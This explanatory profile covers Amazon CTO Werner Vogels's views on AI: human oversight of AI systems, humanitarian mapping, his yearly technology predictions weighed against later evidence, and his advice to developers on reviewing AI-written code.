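# Werner Vogels on AI risk, responsible technology and the engineer's role

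## Who is Werner Vogels, and what does he want AI used for?

Werner Vogels is a Dutch computer scientist who has been Amazon's chief technology officer since 2005. His field is distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers and have to keep working when some of those computers stop. He worked at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, went back to university for a doctorate, and joined Amazon in 2004, according to an interview in Communications of the ACM. He was one of the main architects of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power and storage to other organisations.

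Vogels nearly ignored the phone call that led to his job at Amazon. The company wanted him to give a talk about his research, but he thought of it as "a bookshop, a web server, and a database", he told Hughes (2026) in *Inside AWS At 20*. Then he saw that no commercial software could cope with Amazon's scale and that its engineers were building everything themselves. Amazon hoped that an academic would bring more structure to that work. Once AWS existed, his role shifted towards talking to customers and telling the engineers what they needed. Much of what he knows about AI in use therefore comes from a wide range of organisations, but only ones that are already AWS customers.

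His best-known maxim is "everything fails all the time". In a large enough system some disk, network link or data centre is always broken, so engineers should design the system to survive failures, for instance by keeping copies of a database in three data centres. Vogels likewise assumes that an AI system will get some things wrong, and he wants limits and people in place to catch the errors. Copying an AI model gives less protection than copying a database, because database copies seldom fail together but copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes. Something of a different kind has to check the model's work, and for Vogels that is often a person.

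He sets out these views on his blog, All Things Distributed, in yearly prediction posts, and at events such as the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva and the DLD conference in Munich. His largest platform was re:Invent, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas, where he gave a keynote every year from 2012 to 2025, according to an attendee's account, *Think in Context*. His last keynote was about how software developers should change. He told the audience that he was giving up the keynote but staying at Amazon, and said "This is my decision", according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels foresees rise of the 'renaissance developer'* (2025). Amazon (2026) still used his old title when it published his latest predictions on November 24, 2026. Matt Wood, chief AI and technology officer at AWS, gave the final keynote of re:Invent 2026 on December 3, according to *AI is expanding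 ambition, says AWS tech chief* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

### Amazon's stake

Vogels speaks about AI as an interested party. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly to build AI data centres, up from $128 billion in 2025. AWS sales rose 39% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion, according to Amazon's third-quarter results (2026). AWS brought in less than 25% of the company's sales but $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion operating income. Over the preceding twelve months, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in, mainly because it invested in AI.

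Amazon also owns part of the AI company Anthropic, and booked a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on that investment in the third quarter of 2025. AWS is Anthropic's main partner for training models and has signed computing deals worth up to $100 billion with OpenAI, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. AWS sells access to both companies' models and makes its own, including the Nova family and Ergo, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

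Amazon can benefit even from advice by Vogels that sounds disinterested. At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, he told Nolan (2026), in *Companies are shifting toward cheaper open-source AI models to rein in costs*, that most problems do not need the biggest and most expensive model. That is probably sound engineering, and it may save a customer a good deal of money. But a company that downloads a free model still has to rent computers to run it, which is a service AWS sells. Fortune (2025) noted his vested interest in the technologies Amazon creates when it introduced an earlier set of his predictions. It is therefore sensible to look for claims of his that somebody else can check.

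### AI that already works

Most of the new spending goes on generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request. Much of it rests on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to write, answer questions and code. An AI agent uses such a model to take actions, such as running code or making bookings. TMTPost's *Werner Vogels谈亚马逊的AI理念*, a Chinese report on Vogels's visit to Shenzhen in October 2026, describes how he distinguishes chatbots from agents. A person reads a chatbot's output before it has consequences, but an agent's action, such as changing a flight, takes effect directly. He therefore wants guardrails, which are limits around an AI system that block or check some of its outputs or actions.

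Vogels is optimistic about AI, but his favourite evidence predates the generative AI boom. He likes a remark he credits to John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, that once something works, people stop calling it AI. He wants companies to remember older uses such as fingerprint recognition, text-to-speech and the analysis of breast scans before they buy the newest technology. In *AI for Now* (2026), the transcript of a talk he gave in Amsterdam in the early months of the boom, he declined to discuss large language models at length and went through older uses of AI instead.

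One came from the International Rice Research Institute near Manila, which keeps a frozen collection of rice varieties. Staff had to inspect incoming seeds by eye, and the queue grew so long that many seeds were lost before they reached the freezer. The institute put a camera above the seeds and used computer vision to flag the bad ones. Vogels said that productivity rose by 30 to 40% and that the backlog disappeared. It is a good example of what he admires, because a modest system cleared a dull bottleneck and the result matters to people who grow food.

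The medical case is easier to test. Vogels cited a Swedish study in which AI found 30% more breast cancers than a single radiologist and did as well as two radiologists reading independently. He concluded that AI would assist radiologists, not replace them. Gommers and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. This supports Vogels's main point, but interim results from the same trial also showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. Radiologists are still involved, but each scan needs less of their time, so a hospital could either screen more women or employ fewer readers.

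### Who is in whose loop

Vogels wants people to own and direct their work, and to use AI where it can help. In *Werner Vogels' Tech Predictions for 2026 and Beyond* he wrote of "AI in the human loop, not the other way around". This reverses "human in the loop", a phrase engineers often use to mean that a person checks or approves what an automated system does.

In *AI for Now*, Vogels uses Amazon's handling of fraud to illustrate his view that AI makes predictions and people make decisions. Amazon has records of billions of past orders and knows which were fraudulent. It uses them to build a model that scores each new order for how likely it is to be fraudulent. An order with a high score goes to a person to investigate rather than being cancelled automatically.

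"AI in the human loop" seems to mean that people choose the purpose and set the bounds, with closer supervision where the stakes are higher. It cannot mean that a person approves every action, because in the same talk Vogels praised pilotless drones that carry medicines to remote parts of Africa. People tell the drone where to go and it works out the rest, including many small decisions in the air. He told TMTPost that in fields with strict regulation, or where lives are at risk, a person may need to review everything before the system acts.

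Amazon Connect Talent, one of Amazon's own products, is an awkward fit with Vogels's phrase "AI in the human loop". It schedules and conducts voice interviews with job applicants "with no human in the loop", in the words of Platformer. A job interview is a judgement about a person, and Vogels says judgement is among the things people are uniquely good at, though one could defend the product on the drone model, since an employer still decides whom to hire. The phrase comes with no clear rule for which steps of a task a machine may do, so a company can apply it to almost any product.

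Vogels asks how new AI systems help people. For several years he has filmed Now Go Build, a series about young companies that use AWS to work on problems he described to Communications of the ACM as hard "in the human sense". The first episode followed a start-up in Jakarta that gave poor Indonesian farmers a verified identity, so they could borrow from a bank instead of moneylenders charging 60% interest. He told Euronews (2024) that AI can create healthy businesses and help solve some of the hardest problems at the same time.

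### Maps for people whom the map leaves out

Vogels gave his fullest account of what AI should be used for in a talk at the AI for Good summit in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Using AI to tackle our planet's most urgent problems* (2025). He spoke mostly about maps, and argued that AI is of little use to people about whom nobody has collected data.

Vogels began with the story of his friend Jim Gray, a database pioneer and winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In January 2007 Gray sailed out of San Francisco and vanished. His friends used government clearances and private contacts to have satellites repositioned over the search area. More than 6,000 volunteers looked through hundreds of thousands of small image tiles on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that divides a large job among many people online, but they never found him. Vogels drew the uncomfortable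 lesson that all this data could be gathered for one well-connected man while whole communities struck by disaster had none, a disparity he called a data divide.

Haiti was his main example. After a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck in January 2010, international rescue teams arrived to find no usable map of Port-au-Prince. They had coordinates but could not tell an alley from a main road or locate critical infrastructure. Within 48 hours, 600 volunteers were using satellite images to build a usable map in OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that anyone can edit. Search and rescue teams, the United Nations, the World Bank and the US Marine Corps all used the result. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which makes maps for disaster response and development, grew out of that effort.

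Vogels blamed the gap on money. Companies make most maps for commercial use, so shopping districts get detailed street views and poor districts may get nothing. Makoko, a settlement in Lagos where some 300,000 people live in houses on stilts, appeared on ordinary maps as blue water, and its residents went without basic services. In 2019 the civic technology organisation Code for Africa began training residents to fly drones and map the settlement themselves, with funding from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team. Residents could then use the map to help rescuers and, as a political tool, to show officials what stood there and what was missing.

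A single survey does not settle the matter, since the world keeps changing under the map. Vogels described four layers that change at different speeds:

| Layer | What it holds | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | Mountains and other landforms | Over decades |
| Infrastructure | Roads and buildings | Year by year |
| Seasonal | Rivers, floods, vegetation | With the seasons |
| Real-time | Weather, human activity, emergencies | Constantly |

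A rescue team needs all of them together. A road mapped correctly last year is no help if it is under water today. Satellites can supply some of this information, but sharp images are often too expensive for small organisations. Phones, ground sensors and cheap drones fill some of the gap.

AI plays a surprisingly small part in the talk's two most striking stories, in which people traced the streets of Port-au-Prince and flew drones over Makoko. This fits Vogels's argument that data must come first, but the stories are better evidence for mapping than for AI. A better example of AI was Clay, a model trained on freely available satellite data. Vogels said it helped a small organisation that cleans up old mines find five times as many methane leaks as before. The clearest link between data and a decision was in Rwanda, where health officials combine maps with health records to work out how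 far pregnant women must walk to a health centre. They use the results to choose where to build the next one, aiming for a walk of no more than an hour. For Haiti, Vogels named the organisations that used the map but did not estimate how much sooner help arrived.

He ended by arguing that if data could save lives, "keeping it private is morally indefensible", and that people who withhold it are complicit in the harm. This is a strong claim, and it has some difficulties. A public map that helps rescuers find a poor settlement can also help anyone who wants to clear the land. Some of his own examples are not obviously open, either. He praised Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, for mapping streets that others had ignored, but described the detailed map only as available through Grab. His formula for solving planetary problems combined open data and powerful AI models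 with cloud infrastructure, which Amazon sells. Amazon does bear real costs, though. Its sponsorship programme hosts more than 300 petabytes of public data for free, and it gave Clay $3.5 million in computing credits.

Vogels returned to the summit in July 2026 and launched an open-source tool that connects AI assistants to AWS's registry of open data. The registry holds over 1,100 datasets from more than 400 organisations, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. Researchers can ask in ordinary language for satellite images under a particular licence, for example, then see what each dataset contains and sample the files before using them. Nolan wrote that the tool should replace searches that used to take hours, which would help scientists at poorer institutions most. Because the tool only finds existing data, someone still has to go out with a drone where the data do not exist, as in Makoko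 in 2019.

### The fellowship

To help people who do such work, Vogels announced the Now Go Build CTO Fellowship in 2024. He runs it with Tech To The Rescue, which pairs charities with technologists. The fellowship offers technology leaders at nonprofits training, mentoring and access to AWS's experts. He introduced the first nine fellows, who worked on disasters and climate, in *Introducing the inaugural Now Go Build CTO Fellows* (2024) on All Things Distributed. Two of them, Petya Kangalova of the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team and Clemence Kyara of Code for Africa, came from the organisations behind the Makoko map. Another, Vijay Solanky of the Watershed Organization Trust in India, combines AI, satellite images and mobile tools to help villages plan for drought.

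Vogels reported in *Now Go Build CTO Fellowship* (2026), on All Things Distributed, that by July 2026 the programme had 24 fellows from 18 countries and had spread into healthcare, education and food security. One project teaches with AI in languages that commercial models do not support. Another sends maternal health advice by text message to women with basic phones. This needs no advanced model, which fits his view that the problem should determine the tool. Many fellows came to technology from other backgrounds, including a lawyer who knew the refugee experience and a student from Mali who had seen what local schools lacked. Vogels's posts describe what the fellows are building and why, largely in the fellows' own words, but do not measure what has changed for the people they serve. The fellowship is also tiny compared with Amazon's AI budget, and it introduces promising organisations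 to Amazon's products. Still, regular access to people who run systems at Amazon's scale could help a charity with a handful of engineers a great deal.

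## What has he predicted, and how have the predictions held up?

Vogels published his first set of yearly predictions on December 17, 2020, according to PPC Land, and has written seven sets. The first, All Things Distributed's *From Schooling to Space* (2020), contained eight predictions. Later sets usually have five, though the one for 2024 has four. In each prediction he describes a trend, gives examples from research and startups, and usually finishes with advice to businesses or the people who build software.

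In a podcast interview, Changelog's *Werner Vogels predicts the future* (2025), Vogels explained why he writes predictions. Forecasts by large technology companies and consultants had always struck him as "a bit self-serving", and he wanted to write about problems he saw on his travels. He gave the example of a company in Nairobi whose machines sell cooking gas for 15 cents at a time, because day labourers cannot afford a $10 canister. But five of the eight predictions in his first set mention Amazon's own products. He also uses predictions to make people act, which makes them harder to score, because the harm he warns of may never happen if everyone heeds the warning.

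| Set | Themes |
|---|---|
| 2024 | AI that understands different cultures; technology for women's health; AI assistants for programmers; job training led by industry |
| 2025 | Work with a social purpose; nuclear and renewable energy; AI tools against disinformation; disaster data from local communities; less distracting devices |
| 2026 | Companion robots; the renaissance developer; quantum-safe encryption; military technology in civilian use; personal AI tutors |
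| 2027 | Computing that borrows from biology; software that defends itself; control over where data is kept; new cures from scientists and AI agents; brain interfaces without surgery |

Only a few of his claims include a date or a number. In 2020 he predicted that connections between machines would reach 50% of all internet connections in 2021, up from 33% in 2018. In his predictions for 2026, he told hospitals and emergency services to expect useful technology from current defence spending within two years. In his predictions for 2027, he said that scientists working with AI agents would cure a disease that medicine can now only manage before the end of the decade, according to Gibson (2026), in *Amazon tech guru gives his predictions for the year ahead*. That claim is the easiest to check, though people may still argue about how much the agents contributed.

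More often he predicts a direction without a deadline. His best forecast of this kind came in December 2021, a year before the generative AI boom, when he put AI-supported software development first on his list of predictions, as FutureCIO reported. He took credit for it in All Things Distributed's *Tech predictions for 2024 and beyond* (2023), citing a survey in which 70% of developers used or planned to use such tools. His 2020 forecast that audio, video and images would continue to replace written text has held up less well, as hundreds of millions of people have since started typing questions to chatbots.

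Other claims are so loose that they are hard to test. In *Tech predictions for 2025 and beyond*, published on All Things Distributed, he wrote that technology "will empower rather than distract us" and that people would come to value purpose at least as much as profit.

Vogels sometimes revisits old forecasts, but he chooses which ones and does not keep score. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks set a deadline of January 1, 2036, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, and he scores his predictions publicly every New Year's Day. One of Changelog's hosts told Vogels that his predictions "mostly come somewhat true in a couple of years", and without deadlines it is hard to judge them more precisely. Three of his predictions from November 2025 are worth examining closely because much relevant evidence has appeared since.

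### Quantum-safe encryption

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical puzzles that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the most common systems, relies on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers somebody multiplied together, which would take an ordinary computer far too long. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, and could solve the puzzle quickly with Shor's algorithm. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer large and reliable enough to do this.

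Vogels argued in All Things Distributed's *Tech predictions for 2026 and beyond* that quantum computers able to break RSA encryption were closer than most organisations assumed. His main evidence was an estimate in a May 2025 paper that factoring a 2048-bit RSA number would take under one million noisy (error-prone) qubits, down from an estimate of 20 million six years earlier. He also pointed to better error correction in chips from Amazon and Google, and to IBM's plan for a fault-tolerant machine by 2029. He concluded that machines able to break RSA and the similar elliptic-curve systems were plausible in about five years. On Changelog he was more careful, and said he did not necessarily want to put a timeline on it.

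He wanted organisations to move well before then to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Attackers already steal encrypted data and store it until they can read it, so a medical record stolen today could be exposed years from now. The large cloud companies had begun to switch. Vogels worried more about old equipment, such as smart meters that lack the processing power for the new methods. He had counted about 56 connected devices in his own house. He suggested placing a newer gateway in front of equipment that nobody can update, to protect its traffic.

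The alarm came a year later and was unrelated to quantum computers. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the new US post-quantum standards do not have these flaws. Both had expected their own switch to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

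It is hard to tell how serious the flaws are because the companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. Three federal agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat", as reported in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. The findings do not break RSA-2048, the system in Vogels's example, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Bloomingbit (2026). In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the joint statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent.

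Vogels was right about what to do. Officials now want everyone to adopt the standards he recommended, and an organisation that followed his advice in November 2025 had a year's head start. He was also probably right that cloud customers would have an easier time than companies with their own data centres, though this claim suits Amazon's business. But he missed the cause of the danger. He expected it to come from better quantum hardware and did not mention that AI might find a flaw in the mathematics.

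He had already answered this objection when he told Changelog that it "doesn't really matter" whether the threat turned out to be quantum computers or "an alien spaceship", because businesses have to protect themselves either way. He is right about the remedy, but the source of the threat does affect the timetable. Quantum hardware improves in stages that companies usually announce, so a utility can follow its progress and replace its meters over several years. A mathematical discovery can arrive without warning, and attackers may not need a rare and expensive machine to use it.

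The new standards are also open to doubt. Some, including ML-KEM, which Vogels recommended by name, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which one of its internal models had found separately from the secret findings. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded that the attack does not break the US standards, but it expects the attack to improve. The standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in the standards.

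One of the Changelog hosts had asked Vogels how anyone could be sure that quantum-safe encryption would stay safe. "Do the work," he replied, and described automated reasoning, which Amazon uses to prove that a program does what its designers intended. Such a proof can rule out mistakes in the code, but it cannot show that the mathematical problems behind the encryption are as hard as mathematicians believe. The weaknesses of 2026 were in those problems, so companies that install the new encryption should make it easy to replace.

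### AI tutors

Vogels hopes that AI will give every child tutoring suited to how that child learns, which only rich families could once afford. He predicted that "in 2026 and beyond" personal AI tutoring would be as common as smartphones.

Most of Vogels's evidence is about how many people use AI. Students can get an AI tutor for $4 a month, and Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, reached 1.4 million of them in its first year. In a British survey, the share of students using any AI tool rose from 66% to 92% in a year, but that share would include students who have a chatbot write their essays. Vogels also cited some effects, including a 65% rise in students' willingness to attempt hard tasks and 5.9 hours a week saved by teachers who use AI. None of his figures shows how much more pupils learned in an ordinary class.

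Three randomised trials reported in 2026 do measure learning, and their results are mixed. In Sierra Leone, teachers led sessions with Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a typical year's progress and would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The result is impressive, though Google was assessing its own product.

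*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor, and students seldom used it. User counts can therefore be misleading, since a company can reach a million students even if many of them hardly ask its tutor anything.

The worst result came from a US university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors. Access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Perhaps students let the tutor do thinking they needed to practise themselves, but the grades alone can't establish the cause.

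The trials differ in the students' ages, the tutor and the way people used it, so averaging their results would make little sense. But the best result came where teachers ran the sessions, which supports Vogels's insistence that teachers are not going away. The Tennessee trial fits less well with his picture of children following their curiosity, since the students had an AI tutor available and mostly didn't use it. The Sierra Leone results are also a problem for his hope of giving poorer children what rich ones have, because the students who were already strong gained most. Access to AI tutors is spreading much as he predicted, but whether they help seems to depend heavily on how a school uses them.

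### Companion robots

Vogels also predicted that robots would help lonely people, especially the elderly. He cited figures showing that loneliness affects one person in six and that social isolation raises the risk of death by 32%. He expected robots to provide a steady presence and handle routine monitoring, while human carers made the complex decisions and built deeper relationships.

Vogels cited a clinical study of Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal. He wrote that 95% of the participants with dementia who regularly interacted with it had beneficial interactions, and that their agitation, depression and loneliness fell. He gave no sample size, duration or comparison group. People who disliked the robot probably did not interact with it regularly, so the 95% may leave them out. Enjoying time with the robot also doesn't mean that someone will be less lonely a month later.

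A good trial would compare Paro with an ordinary soft toy and with a human visitor. Vogels told Changelog that he had seen elderly women happily stroking a fake cat that meows, so some of the benefit may not need advanced AI.

Much of his other evidence shows that people become attached to robots, which is easier to establish than that robots do them good. Between 50% and 80% of people with a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner give it a name. In an experiment by the MIT researcher Kate Darling, as Vogels tells it, people who had played with a toy dinosaur refused to smash it with a hammer but did not mind smashing another group's. Amazon's team for Astro, its household robot, observed families who treated it as a relative and missed it when it was away. Vogels said that people with such robots take their medicine far more reliably because the robot finds and reminds them, a practical benefit that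 could be properly measured.

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries gives a reason for caution. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), a third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. This is a correlation, and lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI. The survey is also weak evidence about a robot seal in a nursing home. When a Changelog host suggested that robots might be an antidote to loneliness, Vogels called them an assistant and added that "people are still lonely". This is more believable than the "genuine emotional connection" he promised in the post.

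His prediction came with the condition that companies building companion robots have strong controls, so that the robots never exploit people's trust to influence their decisions or shape their beliefs. He is right to worry, since the attachment that makes a robot comforting also makes it persuasive. But a robot that reminds someone to take a pill is also influencing a decision, so his rule depends on what counts as exploitation. Amazon would be a good test case because it makes a companion robot, Astro, and also runs a very large shop. Vogels has praised its voice assistant, Alexa, for letting customers buy things by speaking. He did not say whether Astro would break his rule by recommending a product to a lonely owner, and he left the controls to the companies that profit from the robots.

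### What would settle the 2027 claims?

In *Tech predictions for 2027 and beyond*, Vogels (2026) described some of his latest predictions as a reality check and others as a look at what may be possible over the next decade. Vellante (2026), who had discussed the predictions with Vogels, wrote in *Predictions 2027 and beyond* that security and control over data are already everyday concerns for companies, but that living neural systems and everyday brain interfaces "have much further to mature".

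For biological computing, his main example is Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that grows human neurons on silicon chips. Its CL1 computer typically keeps about 200,000 neurons alive and runs on 25 to 30 watts. Vogels wrote that in work with the Honda Research Institute, the neurons learned a navigation task and outperformed machine learning systems tuned for it. He also compared a rack of 30 CL1s, which draws under 1,000 watts, with a forthcoming rack of AI chips that may draw about 600,000 watts. The comparison doesn't account for how much work each rack does. The AI chips can run a large language model, while the neurons have so far managed navigation, parts of the video game Doom and some control of robots.

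A fairer test would give neurons and chips the same task and the same amount of practice, then count all the electricity used, including whatever keeps the cells alive. Vogels would have a strong case if independent laboratories repeated the Honda result under those conditions and customers then chose neurons because they were cheaper, but not if neurons were still used only in demonstrations in ten years' time.

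His actual prediction is much harder to refute. He expects computing's next big advance to come from learning how living things achieve so much with so few resources, and he sets no deadline. Almost any gain in efficiency could pass for a success, because he also counts silicon chips whose connections strengthen with use and software that helps AI agents forget unimportant things.

Vogels expects brain interfaces that need no surgery to become part of daily life by the end of the decade, according to Inside BCI's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels predicts non-invasive brain interfaces in daily life* (2026). He argues that few healthy people would accept an implant, and cites a YouGov survey across 17 markets in which only one person in five would consider a brain chip.

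His main technical evidence comes from Meta. Nine volunteers each spent about ten hours typing sentences while a scanner measured the magnetic fields of their brains, and an AI model then reconstructed the sentences with 39% of the words wrong. That is remarkable for a device outside the skull. But the method requires people to sit still in a magnetically shielded room. And because the volunteers were moving their fingers to type, the study does not yet show that the system would work for people who cannot move, whom Vogels expects to be among the first to benefit.

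Simpler equipment performs much worse. *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested magnetic scans and scalp electrodes, which are far easier to turn into a headset. Its model got 29% of characters wrong with the scanner and 65% with the electrodes. Wearable magnetic sensors may match the scanner's accuracy, and Meta's system held up with only a quarter or half of the scanner's sensors. According to Atlantico's *Connexion cerveau-machine* (2026), the researcher Damien Coyle thinks common wearable interfaces are possible in five to ten years, which is after Vogels's deadline.

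For his prediction to hold, a device that works at home would have to be on general sale by the end of 2030, and large numbers of people would have to use it every day to carry out their intentions. A headband that only tracks sleep or attention should not count. Vogels says he is most excited by the prospect of interfaces that amplify creativity, judgement and memory, but none of the research he cites has demonstrated this, even in a laboratory.

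## What does he say engineers owe when AI writes the code?

Vogels gave his fullest answer in his last re:Invent keynote, in December 2025. Developers in every country he visited had been asking him whether AI would take their jobs. According to the machine-made transcript in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, he answered "Maybe," because AI would automate some tasks and make some skills obsolete. But he said developers themselves would not become obsolete if they kept learning.

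Vogels argued mainly from history. The keynote opened with a film in which each generation of programmers hears that its trade is about to end, first because a new language will let anyone write code, then because drag-and-drop tools will, and then because cloud computing will mean fewer engineers. Vogels learned assembly language, in which a programmer spells out nearly every instruction to the processor. Compilers, which translate more readable languages into those instructions, took over most of that work. Cloud services later freed developers from buying and installing hardware. Each time, developers learned new skills and built larger systems.

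This history is a good reason to doubt that programming is about to vanish, but an AI agent is less predictable than a compiler. A compiler follows fixed rules, and the programming language defines what each line means, so programmers can usually trust the result without reading it. An AI agent works from ordinary English, which has no such definitions, and may write two different programs from the same request, so someone has to check whether either is what the customer wanted.

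Vogels gave this job to the "renaissance developer", a name he had introduced a week earlier in his predictions for 2026. "You need polymaths like Da Vinci," he told Brady (2025), in *Amazon CTO's 2026 tech predictions include the dawn of the 'renaissance developer'*. In the keynote he listed five qualities:

| Quality | What Vogels asks for | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Experiment, and expect to fail | People learn a language by making mistakes in conversation |
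| Systems thinking | See how one change affects the whole | Wolves returned to Yellowstone and the vegetation recovered |
| Communication | Describe precisely what a system should do | Amazon ranks parts of its homepage by how badly it needs them |
| Ownership | Answer for the quality of the software | Customer service staff can halt sales of a faulty product |
| Breadth | Add wide knowledge to deep skill in one field | Jim Gray diagnosed a badly laid-out database from the sound of its disks |

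Most of this would have been good advice before generative AI, but AI makes some of it, such as systems thinking, more urgent. When a service is slow because it is overloaded, thousands of programs retrying their requests will overload it further. An agent that sees only one of those programs can easily add the retry, since it looks like a sensible fix for an unanswered request, and it takes someone who knows the wider system to spot the danger.

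### Verification debt

Developers learn how a program works by writing it. When an AI agent writes it, they have to work out what it does from the finished code. Vogels calls the resulting backlog "verification debt".

Suppose an agent produces 2,000 lines of code a day and a careful engineer can understand 500. After a five-day week, the team has 7,500 lines that nobody understands. It can slow the agent down, find more reviewers or release the code unread. Releasing it unread is tempting because the code seems to run and a customer is waiting. But next week's code then builds on this week's, so a reviewer must understand both to catch up.

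AI's mistakes make the backlog harder to clear. Vogels said that models make up features of other software and produce designs that are far too elaborate or don't account for how the rest of the system works. These mistakes read as confidently as correct code, so a reviewer can't tell from the style which parts might be wrong.

Programmers already use the term "technical debt" for the future work they create when they take a shortcut. Vogels has defended it as a deliberate choice. In WeAreDevelopers' *Fireside Chat with Werner Vogels*, he discussed how a team might use a quick tool to build a prototype and learn from it sooner. Verification debt is more dangerous because the team may not know whether the code it hasn't read is fine or could leak customers' records.

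The debt sometimes falls on someone other than the person who created it. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, complained in September 2026 of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. An employee who sends them can look very productive while slowing down everyone else.

### Write down what you want first

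Vogels's first remedy is to write a specification before anyone generates the code, stating what the software should and should not do. He pointed to the Apollo guidance system, whose 145,000 lines of code followed meticulous specifications. He then handed the stage to Clare Liguori, an engineer on Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool built around this method.

Liguori had noticed that AI gave her good code for the wrong program. If someone tells an agent "build me a web trivia game", it could build perhaps a million different games, but the user probably has only one in mind. Kiro therefore first drafts requirements, a design and a list of tasks, which the developer corrects before Kiro writes the program.

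One of her team's own features shows how this can expose an ambiguity. Kiro's agent could take a long time to finish, so developers switched to other work and didn't notice when it stopped. Suppose one of them asks for "a notification when the agent needs me". A draft requirement might read:

> When the agent is waiting for an answer, show a notification.

A developer who reads this can immediately see that it doesn't cover an agent that has finished its work. That agent isn't waiting for an answer, so it would sit idle without telling anyone, which was half of the original problem. The developer can add a second requirement for finished work, and then has to decide what should happen if the agent's window is already open on the screen. Settling these questions on paper takes a few minutes, but it would take longer once the agent had written the code and someone had to work out why no notification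 appeared.

In the real project, the written requirements helped the team decide which events should trigger a notification. The design stage was even more useful. The team had expected a small change, but Kiro proposed an entirely new notification system inside the agent's code. The developers saw this before Kiro built it and moved the work to the underlying editor, which could use an existing notification system.

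Liguori said the team finished the feature in about half the time it would otherwise have taken. That estimate comes from the makers of a product Amazon sells, and developers can be poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In an experiment with tools from early 2025, the research group METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to time the work.

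Specifications also help only if developers read them. Liguori's team tried describing the whole system in one document and found that it sometimes became overwhelmingly long on real projects. If an agent also writes the specification, a tired developer can approve it without reading it. The method works because a page of requirements is easier to check than thousands of lines of code, so it stops working once the requirements are just as hard to get through.

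### Mechanisms and good intentions

Vogels thinks telling people to be careful is not enough. In Amazon's early years, its founder, Jeff Bezos, sat beside a customer service agent as a call came in. She correctly predicted from the caller's order history that they would return a table. About 70% of those tables came back because the supplier packed them badly. Everyone at Amazon already wanted customers to receive undamaged tables, but the agent had no way to act on what she knew. Bezos had the company build a button that let agents take a product off sale until somebody fixed the problem. He borrowed the idea from Toyota, where a worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

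Vogels calls such a device a mechanism, and he wants software teams to build their own. Whenever a change might put stored data at risk, the engineers behind S3, Amazon's data storage service, hold a special review to list the possible threats and the protection against each. Other teams add automated tests, which run the software on chosen inputs and block a release if the results are wrong. Tests are easy to rerun, but an agent that has misunderstood a request may build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

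Vogels puts the most emphasis on code review, in which another engineer reads a change before release. He admits that everybody hates it, but he wants more of it, especially between people. Senior engineers recognise patterns from past failures, while juniors often notice details that others no longer see. Juniors also learn the craft through reviews, so a company that automates them all may save time but eventually have fewer good reviewers.

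### Who answers for the mistake

All these practices rest on a rule that Vogels repeated throughout the keynote: "the work is yours, not that of the tools". He compared developers who accept whatever an AI tool gives them to gamblers pulling a lever. In July 2026 he made the same point about answering to regulators, as banks and hospitals must. "You can't say to the regulator, oh, AI made a mistake," he told Nolan (2026) in *Amazon's CTO on how developers can ride the AI-powered coding wave*.

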